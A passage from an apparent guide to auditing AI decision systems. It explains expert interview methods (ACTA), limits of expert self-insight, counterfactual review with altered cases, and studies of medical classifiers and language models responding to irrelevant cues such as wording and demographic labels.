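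A fire commander who worked through a fire on a freezing night said that on arrival he would account for the occupants by name. He would ask the neighbours who was inside but not take their word for it. He would also watch for signs that the building might collapse, such as cracking walls, groaning floors and metal girders that click or pop. A novice might open the attic to let the smoke out, which would draw the fire upwards.

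The simulation interview has an advantage for audits over the first two interviews because every expert sees the same case. Differences between their answers therefore cannot come from having different incidents in mind. An auditor can also give the case to the system later, if the system accepts that kind of input.

The interviewer then combines the answers from all the experts in a *cognitive demands table*. Each row describes a difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, the errors people commonly make and the cues and strategies experts use. One row from the firefighting interviews was "Knowing where to search after an explosion". Its cues and strategies included the commander's points about victims and chemicals, as well as the type of building and the chance of another explosion.

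Militello and colleagues recommend interviewing three to five experts. In their trials, they scheduled three hours for each expert. Interviewing five would therefore take about 15 hours of the experts' time, plus the interviewer's preparation, which is modest for a system that will make thousands of decisions.

The interviewer also needs some standing with the expert. Gore and colleagues taught ACTA to 25 experienced staff at a company that makes petroleum additives, who then interviewed one another. Some of the accounts were much less detailed than others. The participants blamed a difference in seniority and an interviewee who seemed to think that turning up was enough and gave short, sometimes condescending answers. A hospital that sends its newest data analyst to interview a senior consultant may have the same problem.

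### Does the training make a difference?

To evaluate ACTA, Militello and colleagues recruited 23 graduate students in psychology who knew nothing about the jobs they would study. Twelve interviewed fire commanders, and the other 11 interviewed electronic warfare technicians, who analyse signals to identify threats to a ship.

All the students attended a two-hour introduction to cognitive task analysis, which included how to fill in a cognitive demands table. Eleven of them then had six hours of training in the ACTA interviews. The other 12 prepared their own questions and interviewed the experts as they thought best. Each student led one interview and watched another, then spent up to four hours completing a cognitive demands table, writing learning objectives for a course and revising part of a training manual. Researchers and experts in the two jobs rated the results.

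| | Fire: ACTA | Fire: own questions | Warfare: ACTA | Warfare: own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table entries about thinking, not just facts or actions | 92% | 93% | 94% | 80% |
| Table content that only experienced staff would know | 95% | 93% | 90% | 79% |
| Table content relevant to a commander or supervisor | 73% | 88% | 87% | 93% |
| Importance of manual changes (1 to 3) | 2.06 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.10 |
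| Importance of learning objectives (1 to 3) | 2.68 | 2.67 | 2.30 | 2.44 |
| Learning objectives rated accurate | 94% | 91% | 51% | 58% |

The ACTA group was not consistently better. Its largest advantages were in electronic warfare, but in both jobs the other group's tables contained more material relevant to a commander or supervisor. Militello and colleagues were surprised to find so few differences. The clearest difference was in the students' confidence in leading an interview, which averaged 4.18 out of 5 in the ACTA group and 3.25 in the other.

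Each cell of the experiment had only five or six students, and the students varied a lot within each group, so only a very large effect would have shown up reliably. The comparison was also narrower than it looks, because both groups had been introduced to the cognitive demands table. Some of the students without ACTA training may have used the table's headings as an interview guide. If so, knowing what kind of answer to look for may matter more than the exact wording of the probes. The experiment cannot confirm this, because no group went without the introduction to the table.

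The claim in the report's summary that the methods are usable and help people develop important, accurate training materials is fair for the firefighting half of the study, but students who made up their own questions did about as well. For electronic warfare, only about half of the learning objectives were accurate in either group. The experts who rated them could sometimes tell what a student had meant but said the wording was wrong. An auditor should therefore learn the vocabulary of a job before the interviews and have an expert check the finished table.

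Two gaps matter more for an audit than for a training course. First, nobody knows how much the students missed. The researchers had planned to compare their tables with the results of longer interviews by experienced analysts, but they could not recruit enough experts to complete the comparison. They suspected that a shorter method gathers less, and the fact that the surgeons left out a third of the steps even after probing suggests the same. Second, the experts rated whether the material was accurate and important for teaching, but they did not check whether the cues in it had influenced anyone's decisions.

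The report ends with the question of whether software could take over part of the interview, or whether experts could interview themselves. A language model can now present all eight probes, but recognising when an answer is too general and needs a follow-up is harder. Measuring how well a model does this would require a comparison like the report's, with more interviewers.

### When two experts disagree

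Two instructors in electronic warfare independently rated the importance of the students' changes to the training manual, and agreed on only 34.2% of them. The ratings had three levels, so if this figure counts exact matches, instructors choosing at random would have agreed about as often. The two firefighting instructors agreed on 76.1%.

The researchers learned from talking to the two electronic warfare instructors that the job varies a great deal with the type of ship. The instructors had served on different types and were teaching different courses, one on basic tactics and the other an introduction to the equipment, so they were in effect rating the material for different jobs. Militello and colleagues used only the ratings of the instructor with the most recent and extensive experience at sea. The electronic warfare ratings in the table might have been quite different if they had used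 the other instructor's.

Choosing one rater was reasonable for a study of interview methods but would be a poor choice for an audit. If the system will serve both types of ship, the disagreement is itself a finding, because a cue that matters on one type may not matter on the other.

### Do experts know what drives their judgement?

The main objection to asking experts for their cues is that they may not know them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause and report that, though this may feel to them like introspection. For example, people said they chose a pair of nylon stockings for its knit or weave, when its position on the table had influenced them.

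One experiment they report, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, is close to a professional decision. Women read a file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants judged how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Because only some files contained each detail, the researchers could work out its actual average effect on each judgement.

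The participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects for intelligence, but only −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Another group, who had not seen any file, guessed how each detail would affect such judgements. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports, and were just as accurate for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common theories about what influences people, which happen to be right about intelligence.

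Experts may not describe accurately how they decide, which is a serious problem for an audit based on interviews. A radiologist who says she looks at the edges of a shadow may be describing how she decides or repeating what the textbook says. If a developer then finds that the system ignores the edges, the developer may not know whether it is the system or the radiologist's account that differs from how she actually decides.

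The experiment has limits. Each correlation rests on only five details, so one unusual value could change it a great deal. The participants were also judging a stranger on a task they had never practised. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues more broadly that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that a match between participants and observers does not show where the participants' answers came from, since two people can give the same answer for different reasons.

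Studies of working professionals compare the weights people say they give each cue with the weights a regression finds in their decisions. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) did this with stockbrokers in *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making* and found that brokers who had been in business longer tended to describe their weights less accurately. That fits the idea that practice makes a skill harder to explain. But Slovic and colleagues told readers to treat the experiment as "a methodological illustration" because of limits in the sample and the cases.

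A mismatch between stated and calculated weights can also have more than one cause. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies have to recover two policies, one from the person's decisions and one from the person's description. Either attempt can go wrong. If applicants with high incomes also tend to have large debts, regression may divide the weight between income and debt inaccurately. A loan officer who knows that debt matters more may not know whether to give it 60 points out of 100 or 80.

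### Better ways of asking

ACTA interviewers ask about particular incidents, which avoids some of these difficulties. A commander asked "How do you decide where to search?" may offer a general theory, but asking him about one explosion in one row of offices makes him recall what he knew at the time. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can report their reasons correctly when the cues that influenced them come easily to mind and are plausible causes, and few other causes are plausible. Recalling an incident helps with the first condition by bringing the cues to mind.

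It does not help much with the other two, and it adds a delay. Nisbett and Wilson expect reports to become less accurate and more stereotyped as time passes. The simulation interview avoids most of that delay, but this does not guarantee accurate reports, because most of the mistaken reports they reviewed came within seconds or minutes of the judgement.

Their paper also suggests that interviewers should ask most persistently about what people are likely to overlook, which includes the order in which they saw things, the surroundings, other people's posture and tone of voice, and anything that failed to happen. The anomalies probe partly covers things that failed to happen if the interviewer also asks about events that the expert expected but did not see. Experts are unlikely to mention the order of cases unprompted, although it can affect their ratings.

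Before interviewing the nurses, an auditor could also ask a few people who have never worked in triage to guess which signs matter. If these outsiders guess everything on the nurses' list, the interviews may have collected only common knowledge. An item they didn't guess, such as holding your breath to listen for a victim, is more likely to come from experience, although it could still be a myth shared within the profession.

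Another approach is to ask experts to recognise their own policy instead of describing it. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could often pick out a statistical description of their own policy from a set that included other people's. This suggests that people know more about their policies than they can put into words. Auditors can easily run a similar test. If five clerks have each checked enough invoices to fit a formula, the auditor can show each clerk all five formulas and ask which is hers. If the clerks were only guessing, about one in five would be right.

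*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports less encouraging results from a similar exercise, in which 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had calculated from their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognise a calculated policy may therefore find such descriptions hard to tell apart, so the failure is weak evidence that the calculation is wrong.

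Interviews have also produced cues that other people could use. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026), the lead developer of ACTA, looks back on a project at a children's hospital. Her team interviewed clinicians about sepsis cases and listed the critical cues, including the signs used to assess blood flow to the hands and feet. She reports that training based on the interviews improved the recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes. If the training caused the improvement, that is good evidence that the cues are useful. But a cue can be a valid sign of sepsis without being the sign that made an experienced doctor suspicious, and an audit that compares a system with its experts has to establish which cues the experts used.

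This evidence supports using interviews to propose cues but not to confirm them. The auditor should write down what the experts said and later check it against what they do, by giving altered cases to the experts as well as to the system.

### From the summary table to an audit list

A cognitive demands table describes what is hard about a task, whereas an audit list needs predictions of how each cue should affect the decision. The table below shows part of an audit list for the imagined system that recommends where to search first. The first three rows use the fire commander's answers, and the others are invented.

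| Cue | Should it change the recommendation? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Where people are likely to be | Yes, search there first if it is safe | Described in an incident |
| Dangerous chemicals nearby | Yes, because of the risk to the crew | Described in an incident |
| Source of the fire or explosion | Yes in most fires, less after an explosion | Described as a novice's error |
| Fire station that sent the crew | No | Experts said no when asked |
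| Crew's position ten minutes after arrival | No, it is a result of the decision | Time stamps |
| Neighbour's claim that the building is empty | Experts disagree | Different answers to the same case |

The cues that should change the decision come mostly from the column for cues and strategies. Each entry needs to include how the cue should change the decision, since a system could respond to dangerous chemicals by sending the crew towards them. Many entries also need a condition, because the effect of a cue can depend on other cues. *Analyzing the expert judge* (Slovic, 1969) found this in two stockbrokers who rated stocks using 11 factors. For both of them, the effect of one factor often depended on the others. Whether the crew should search the source of an explosion also depends on other cues. If the list only included the source as a cue that matters, a system that always searched there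 would appear to be correct.

The cues that should not change the decision are harder to collect, because experts rarely mention things they ignore. The column for common errors provides a few. For the rest, the auditor can go through every field the system receives and ask, "If everything else about this case were the same, would this change your decision?" The condition is important because the triage nurse might agree that she can learn something from a patient's wheelchair, even though it may add nothing once she has seen the patient's skin and pulse. Mixing in some questions about cues that obviously matter helps keep the expert from saying no out of habit.

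The auditor should add any fields that look suspicious in the record, such as those that staff fill in after the decision, the expert's previous action, and the site or equipment. Experts may not know these fields exist.

The list of cues that should not matter should include names, addresses and other details that the law or the organisation rules out, whatever the experts say and even if they use them. The admissions panel at St George's, for example, would probably not have told an interviewer that it marked applicants down for being women. The auditor should record separately whether the experts appear to use these cues, because the remedy is different if they do.

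Before recording a disagreement between experts, the auditor should check that they actually disagree. Militello and colleagues tried to count how many entries different students' tables had in common, but gave up because they could not decide whether "look of the smoke" and "color and movement of smoke" were the same cue. Experts may also describe the same cue in different words. Or they may work in different conditions, as the two electronic warfare instructors did, and the entry can then say that the cue matters on one type of ship but not on another. The system will need to know which type of ship it is on.

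If the experts still disagree about a case, the list should show who holds which view. Suppose one commander would send the crew elsewhere when a neighbour says the building is empty, and another would search it anyway. The auditor can report what the system does, but the fire service has to decide which commander the system should copy.

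## Testing the system and the experts on altered cases

An audit list is a set of predictions, for example that a blood culture order should not affect a triage decision. An auditor can test them by *counterfactual review*, changing one cue in a case while keeping the rest and comparing how the system's and the experts' decisions change. Collier's test at St George's was a rough version of this, with only one applicant and no comparison with the admissions panel.

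### Making and judging the pairs

The auditor picks a cue from the list and draws a sample of cases like those the system will meet in use. For each case, the auditor makes a copy that differs only in that cue. This is easy with a table of fields but takes more care with free text. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to a patient's description, such as "Language: Requires interpreter at triage", and leaves the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings alone. This makes the altered version slightly longer than the original, so the auditor also makes a third version with a neutral phrase, such as the day of the week. If the system reacts to that as well, it may be reacting to any extra text.

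Experts then check that each altered case could occur in practice. They might reject a case in which an unconscious patient describes her pain. These experts should not later judge the altered cases themselves, because they know what the auditor changed.

Next, the auditor runs the system on every original and every altered copy. If the system is a language model, each version needs a fresh session, because the model's first answer may influence its second. *Same Facts, Different Updates* tests this by having models allocate medical resources between two people. The models then received the problem again with one extra sentence about the patients, either with or without their previous answer included. The paper reports that whether the previous answer was included affected the models' behaviour.

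Finally, experts decide the same cases without knowing which ones the auditor altered, which cue is under test or what the system decided. A nurse who sees both versions of a case in one sitting will probably spot the difference and may guess its purpose. The auditor can show her the second version several weeks later, mixed in with unrelated cases, or give it to another nurse. If different nurses judge the two versions, ordinary disagreement between them will look like an effect of the cue, so the auditor should also repeat some unaltered cases in the same way to see how often decisions on identical cases differ.

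### Reading the change rates

The *change rate* is the share of pairs in which the altered version gets a different decision from the original:

change rate = pairs with different decisions / all pairs.

The auditor calculates it separately for the system and the experts. Suppose "blood culture ordered" is one of many fields that a hospital's triage system uses. The auditor takes the records of 100 patients with this field ticked and removes the tick. The auditor then takes the records of 100 patients who are not confused and adds sudden confusion, a possible sign of sepsis.

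| Alteration | System's decisions changed | Nurses' decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the blood culture tick | 62 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Add confusion | 15 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The first row shows that the system relies heavily on a cue that the nurses barely use. The nurses' three changes may just be inconsistency, if they also change about three decisions in 100 when they see an identical case twice. The auditor chose only patients who had a tick, so the system's 62 changes do not mean that the tick determines 62% of all its decisions. If a fifth of all patients have a tick, as in the earlier nurse example, the tick would determine the decision for about 12% of all patients.

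The second row shows the opposite fault, with the system mostly ignoring confusion, which matters a great deal to the nurses. An auditor who tested only the cues that should not matter would have missed this. The two faults may be connected. If most confused patients in the training record also had a tick, the system could match the nurses' decisions without learning about confusion. Or the staff may usually have described confusion in notes that the system does not read. The change rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

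The direction of the changes also matters. If some of the 15 changes were from urgent to not urgent, the system would be treating confusion as a sign that a case is less urgent. The auditor should report the two directions separately, because opposite changes would cancel out in a simple average.

A change rate can also be low because many cases already have the decision that the altered cue favours. If 80 of the 100 patients were already urgent, adding confusion could make at most 20 more urgent. Choosing patients near the borderline helps, as does recording the probability behind each decision if the system provides one. A fall in that probability from 95% to 55% changes no decision when the threshold is 50%, but it shows that the cue matters.

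Sometimes the system has a backup cue. If another field shows that a doctor has started antibiotics, removing the blood culture tick may not change the system's output, because the antibiotics field provides the same hint. The auditor can test for this by removing both cues.

### How many pairs the auditor needs

If the auditor removes the tick from 100 cases and no decision changes, the system may still use the tick occasionally. Even if removing it changed 3% of decisions in the long run, the chance of seeing no changes in 100 cases would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out a rate much above 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 2%. With no changes in 300 cases, the limit falls to about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 5%. When no decisions change, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

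Even at 1%, the cue could change the decision for up to 100 patients a year if 10,000 arrive with it. The calculation also assumes that the pairs come from separate patients, chosen at random from those the system will be used on. Ten altered copies for each of ten patients provide much less information than one copy for each of 100 patients.

With 100 pairs, the gaps of 59 and 55 points in the example are far too large to be due to chance, but a 5-point gap, such as 15% against 10%, could easily be. False alarms also become more likely as the auditor tests more cues. If the auditor tests 30 irrelevant cues and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, one or two will probably look important. A stricter threshold or a second test on new cases makes false alarms less likely.

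Expert time usually limits the number of pairs. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), researchers paid medical students $60 an hour to judge written cases, and each case took about five minutes. At that rate, having three people judge both versions of 100 cases would take 50 hours and cost $3,000 for a single cue. The auditor can run the system on thousands of pairs and save the experts for the most important cues. These should include the cues that experts say matter, not just those that changed the system's decisions, because otherwise the audit would miss the fault with confusion.

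### Edited film reviews

Researchers in language processing popularised this kind of test around 2020. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. Programs trained on the original reviews did much worse on the edited ones. Training on both versions helped, and was an early form of retraining on an audit's findings.

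Matt Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to testing in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They had experts make small edits to items from ten standard tests, usually to change the correct answer. They called each group of edited items a *contrast set*. Models were up to 25% less accurate on these sets than on the original tests.

Both projects mostly made changes that should alter the answer, such as adding confusion to a triage case. The recent studies of medical language models instead made changes that should not alter it. Passing only the second kind of test is weak evidence of good judgement, since a system that sent every patient to hospital would pass without ever changing its answer.

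### An audit of skin cancer classifiers

One of the most thorough audits starts from the decision instead of the cue. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (first posted in 2023 and later published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five programs that judge whether a photograph shows melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. Two more, DeepDerm and ModelDerm 2018, came from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition.

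For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to alter photographs until the classifier's verdict changed. They rewarded the generator for producing realistic images that stayed close to the original and received the intended verdict. For each photograph, it produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. The researchers also modified an earlier technique so that training would not reward the generator for changing anything the classifier ignored. Any difference between the two versions was therefore likely to be something the classifier used.

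Two dermatologists examined the pairs without knowing which classifier each pair came from or which version it had called malignant. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs they described the differences in their own words, and the team turned these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, which the dermatologists could add to. The study used 192 photographs for each classifier, or 960 pairs. Each dermatologist spent about half an hour on every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours in all.

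| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, especially in the competition classifier | Sound |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Direction varied | Debatable, may indicate age or sun exposure |
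| Hair | Often towards benign, sometimes the reverse | Doubtful, may indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker skin across the image | Direction varied | Probably spurious, from lighting or colour balance |

The classifiers had learned a good deal that dermatologists would recognise. For every classifier, the most common difference between paired images was that one lesion was darker, and the dermatologists noted this in most pairs. The other classifiers treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, but ModelDerm treated them as more likely to be benign in dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. ModelDerm had never trained on dermoscopic images.

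Some mistakes were reasonable. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. Other mistakes were harder to defend, such as a false alarm that depended partly on the texture of the surrounding skin. Alex DeGrave, the lead author, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that the colour and lighting effects are "spurious associations" that should not influence a clinical decision.

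The researchers checked the pinkness result by changing the colour of 20,260 photographs. When the images were made pinker, DeepDerm rated them as less likely to be malignant and Scanoma rated them as more likely, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest effect was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, which runs from 0 to 1. This is a standard counterfactual review of one cue, and the strongest evidence in the study that the generated pairs had revealed a cue the classifiers use. The researchers could not check most other cues this way because they could not reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing something else.

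How often a cue appeared in the pairs is only a rough guide to its importance, because it also depends on how easily the generator can draw the cue and how easily dermatologists can see it. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma, so agreement with experts does not guarantee accuracy. The audited version of ModelDerm was also older than the one approved for use in Europe, so the results may not apply to the approved version.

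### Changing how patients write

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the wording of a patient's message affects a language model's advice. They used 61 questions about cancer patients and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. These add up to 208, but the paper also gives the total as 225. They altered each message in nine ways, including swapping the patient's gender, making the language more hesitant or colourful, and adding typing errors or extra spaces. They excluded conditions for which gender matters, such as ovarian cancer.

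GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered each message several times. Another program recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or have a test or referral. Language models can change their answers even when the message stays the same, so the researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted it from the rate of change after each alteration. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the four models, for five of the alterations.

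| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The result for extra spaces is the most convincing, because they contain no medical information. The result for colourful language is less clear, because the added words can change the meaning. *MedPerturb* used the same kind of alteration, and its instructions called for words such as "really" and "very". A patient who says the pain is very bad has arguably described a worse pain.

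Across the nine alterations, the share of answers that switched to managing at home rose by about 5 percentage points. Wrong switches of this kind, judged against clinicians' answers to the original messages, rose by about 4 percentage points, but overall accuracy did not change.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 written cases. Alterations such as extra spaces and typing errors lowered their accuracy by about 7 points. The paper concludes that the loss is greater in conversation, but its figures do not support this. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the case was a plain description, and by 6.9 to 7.6 points in the three conversational formats.

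No clinician judged the altered messages, so the study cannot compare the models' change rates with experts'. *MedPerturb* came closer by having 36 medical students judge 800 original and altered cases, three per case. When only gender or style had changed, the students' decisions on the original and altered versions matched more closely than the models' did. However, the paper calls the students clinicians. The students also did not agree very well with each other, mostly scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

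In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten practising physicians with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians had an average of 12 years' experience and provided 7,356 judgements in total. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers took the majority view of three physicians on the original case as the correct answer.

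On the original cases, GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians at 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen's by 15.9. MedGemma's accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points, but it was the lowest on the original cases. Testing only with changes that should not affect the answer can therefore miss that a stable model is often wrong.

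The alterations might have accidentally changed the medical meaning of some cases, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. Averaged over the four alterations, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. The paper reports a fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek, but the DeepSeek results it gives for the three questions average 10.9. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence of how steady they are, because the researchers had removed the cases in which the majority answer changed. The analysis does show that models often changed their advice when physicians did not.

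All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more or less sensitive. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes some newer models, such as GLM 4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Adding a short demographic description to the start of a case changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), but the rate varied widely between models. Several versions of the description changed more than 60% of OpenBioLLM's answers, while MedGemma was again the most stable. The paper describes the added text as deliberately artificial, so the rates show what the models are sensitive to, not how often real patients would get different advice.

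### Changing who the patient is

The largest study of this kind tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail for 500 cases.

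In the earlier version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the cases and was not one of the models tested. Two physicians reviewed 200 of the cases, and fewer than 5% needed changes. The researchers made 23 copies of each case with labels for gender, ethnicity, income, housing or sexual orientation, and kept one copy without a label. They asked each model about urgency, testing, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The models included GPT-4o and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families.

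Omar and colleagues calculated that they needed 252 cases per group to detect a small effect, roughly the difference between 50% and 60%, and doubled the number to be safe. They compared the average score for each label with the average for unlabelled cases. This comparison detects a consistent shift in one direction, but it doesn't measure the change rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

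The abstract correctly reports significant bias in all nine models, but the size of the effect varied greatly between questions. Only two models showed significant differences in urgency, and these were about 3%. The differences were much larger for mental health. The paper reports that GPT-4o's recommendations for assessments rose by 73.3% for unhoused patients and 40.6% for transgender men. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that, in the 2025 version, LGBTQIA+ patients received these recommendations about six to seven times as often as other groups.

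A smaller study from 2026 found a similar split in OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that tens of thousands of US physicians use every day. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested it on 100 emergency cases with 20 labels. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment was consistent across labels, but its advice on mental health screening was not, even though it bases its answers on published research. It recommended screening in 78% to 87% of answers about unhoused patients and 22% to 24% of answers about transgender patients, compared with 9% when the case had no label.

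Whether a model is wrong to respond to a label depends partly on the label. Mental illness is more common among people without housing, so a doctor might reasonably screen some of them more readily. A rate of 80% across all emergency complaints still looks excessive, and sexual orientation seems a much weaker reason to order an assessment. The 2024 design compares each model only with itself, so it cannot show whether a response to a label is wrong. The team added a physician baseline for the 2025 version, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). An auditor would have to give doctors the labelled cases to find out whether the labels sway them too.

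### Implausible cases and cues that move together

If the auditor raises a patient's temperature to 40°C but leaves the pulse at 60, the training data may not include that combination. A strange decision would then reflect how the system handles unfamiliar cases, and the auditor might mistake this for an effect of temperature. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends that altered cases remain physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations. This can conflict with changing one cue at a time, because a fever usually raises the pulse.

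Expert screening catches many implausible cases. DeGrave and colleagues excluded any image that either dermatologist rejected because of visible flaws, and kept only photographs that passed for all five classifiers. But screening may leave only the cases that are easy to alter, so the auditor should report how many pairs the experts rejected and why. Generated images can also be very realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images of the retina from real ones. The auditor can instead search the record for real patients who differ in little except the cue, which always gives plausible pairs, although they never match perfectly.

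When two cues normally vary together, the auditor can change both at once and report one result for the pair. If the system responds to the combination of fever and a fast pulse as the nurses do, it may not matter how much weight it gives each. When it does matter, the auditor can test every combination, including unusual ones, and ask experts which occur in practice.

In the generated skin images, the malignant version often had darker skin around the lesion, most noticeably for the competition classifier, which had trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a bias against patients with dark skin or a reaction to poor lighting. Altering existing photographs is unlikely to settle the question. Researchers would have to photograph the same lesions under different lighting, and compare patients with different skin tones under the same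 lighting.

A phrase can also convey more than the auditor intended. "Requires interpreter at triage" is meant to describe language, but a nurse could also infer that the patient's account may be incomplete, and she might sensibly rate the case as more urgent. By having experts decide the same pairs, the auditor can learn whether they think the phrase matters, but not whether they are right.

### Cues nobody listed

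Counterfactual review tests only the cues that someone thought to change. Extra spaces altered the models' advice, but few experts would think to include them in an audit. Indirect signs of a patient's background can also be missed. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) points out that earlier work rarely examined such signs in individual patients' data.

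If cases are recorded as a table of fields, the auditor can look for cues that are not on the list by blanking each field in turn and seeing which decisions change. This takes little effort because only the system has to run, and experts review only the surprising results. But a blank can be informative, since it may mean that nobody ordered a test, so it is safer to replace the value with one from another patient and then check that the altered case is plausible. For images, the auditor can find possible cues without a list by using a generator like the one in the dermatology audit.

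A person still has to interpret the generator's suggestions. DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists describe differences freely, but acknowledged that people might overlook patterns peculiar to the classifiers. The results would not include a slight change in texture that affects the verdict but that a dermatologist would overlook. They would also leave out a feature that was rare in the photographs, such as a patch on the skin.

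### When the experts are swayed too

Experts can also respond to things that should not matter. In *MedPerturb*, medical students judged cases presented as ordinary descriptions, as conversations between two AI programs playing doctor and patient, or as AI-written summaries of those conversations. They recommended more self-management and fewer tests or referrals when they saw the conversations and summaries than when they saw the descriptions. The language models' decisions did not shift in this way. An auditor who used the students' judgements as the standard might wrongly conclude that the models were missing something.

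The students may have been reacting to lost information, because the conversations and summaries can leave out or play down symptoms. So where possible, the auditor should give experts the case in the form they use at work.

Comparing the system with experts can miss prejudice, because the experts may be consistently prejudiced themselves. The St George's program might have looked sound when compared with the St George's panel. For cues that the law or the organisation rules out, the auditor should therefore compare the system's change rate with zero, allowing for random variation, rather than with the experts' rate.

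The experts' rate may be worth investigating separately. *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, 2025) applies the method to people, with sex and gender in emergency triage as the case study. If nurses' decisions change with a patient's sex when nothing medically relevant has changed, the hospital has a problem whether or not it installs a system trained on those decisions.

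## Examining the reasons a system gives and the features it uses

Counterfactual review can confirm that a system uses a cue, but somebody has to think of the cue first. An auditor can get ideas for cues to test from software that scores how much each part of a case contributed to a decision, and from the reasons that a language model writes out. Neither source depends on an expert's list, so either can reveal a cue that nobody expected, but both can also mislead.

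### Scoring the inputs

A simple formula, like the one fitted to the loan officer's ratings, shows how much each cue adds or subtracts. A neural network has no separate term for each cue, so the auditor needs a method for dividing its output among the cues.

One method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, starts with the network's score for an answer such as "horse" and works backwards. At each layer it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel in the photograph has a share. The shares add up to the original score. An *influence map* shows them as colours over the photograph. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

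The two kinds of map can disagree about the same network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared them on a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout by digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks. The relevance maps highlighted the tunnel, but the gradient maps showed no response to it.

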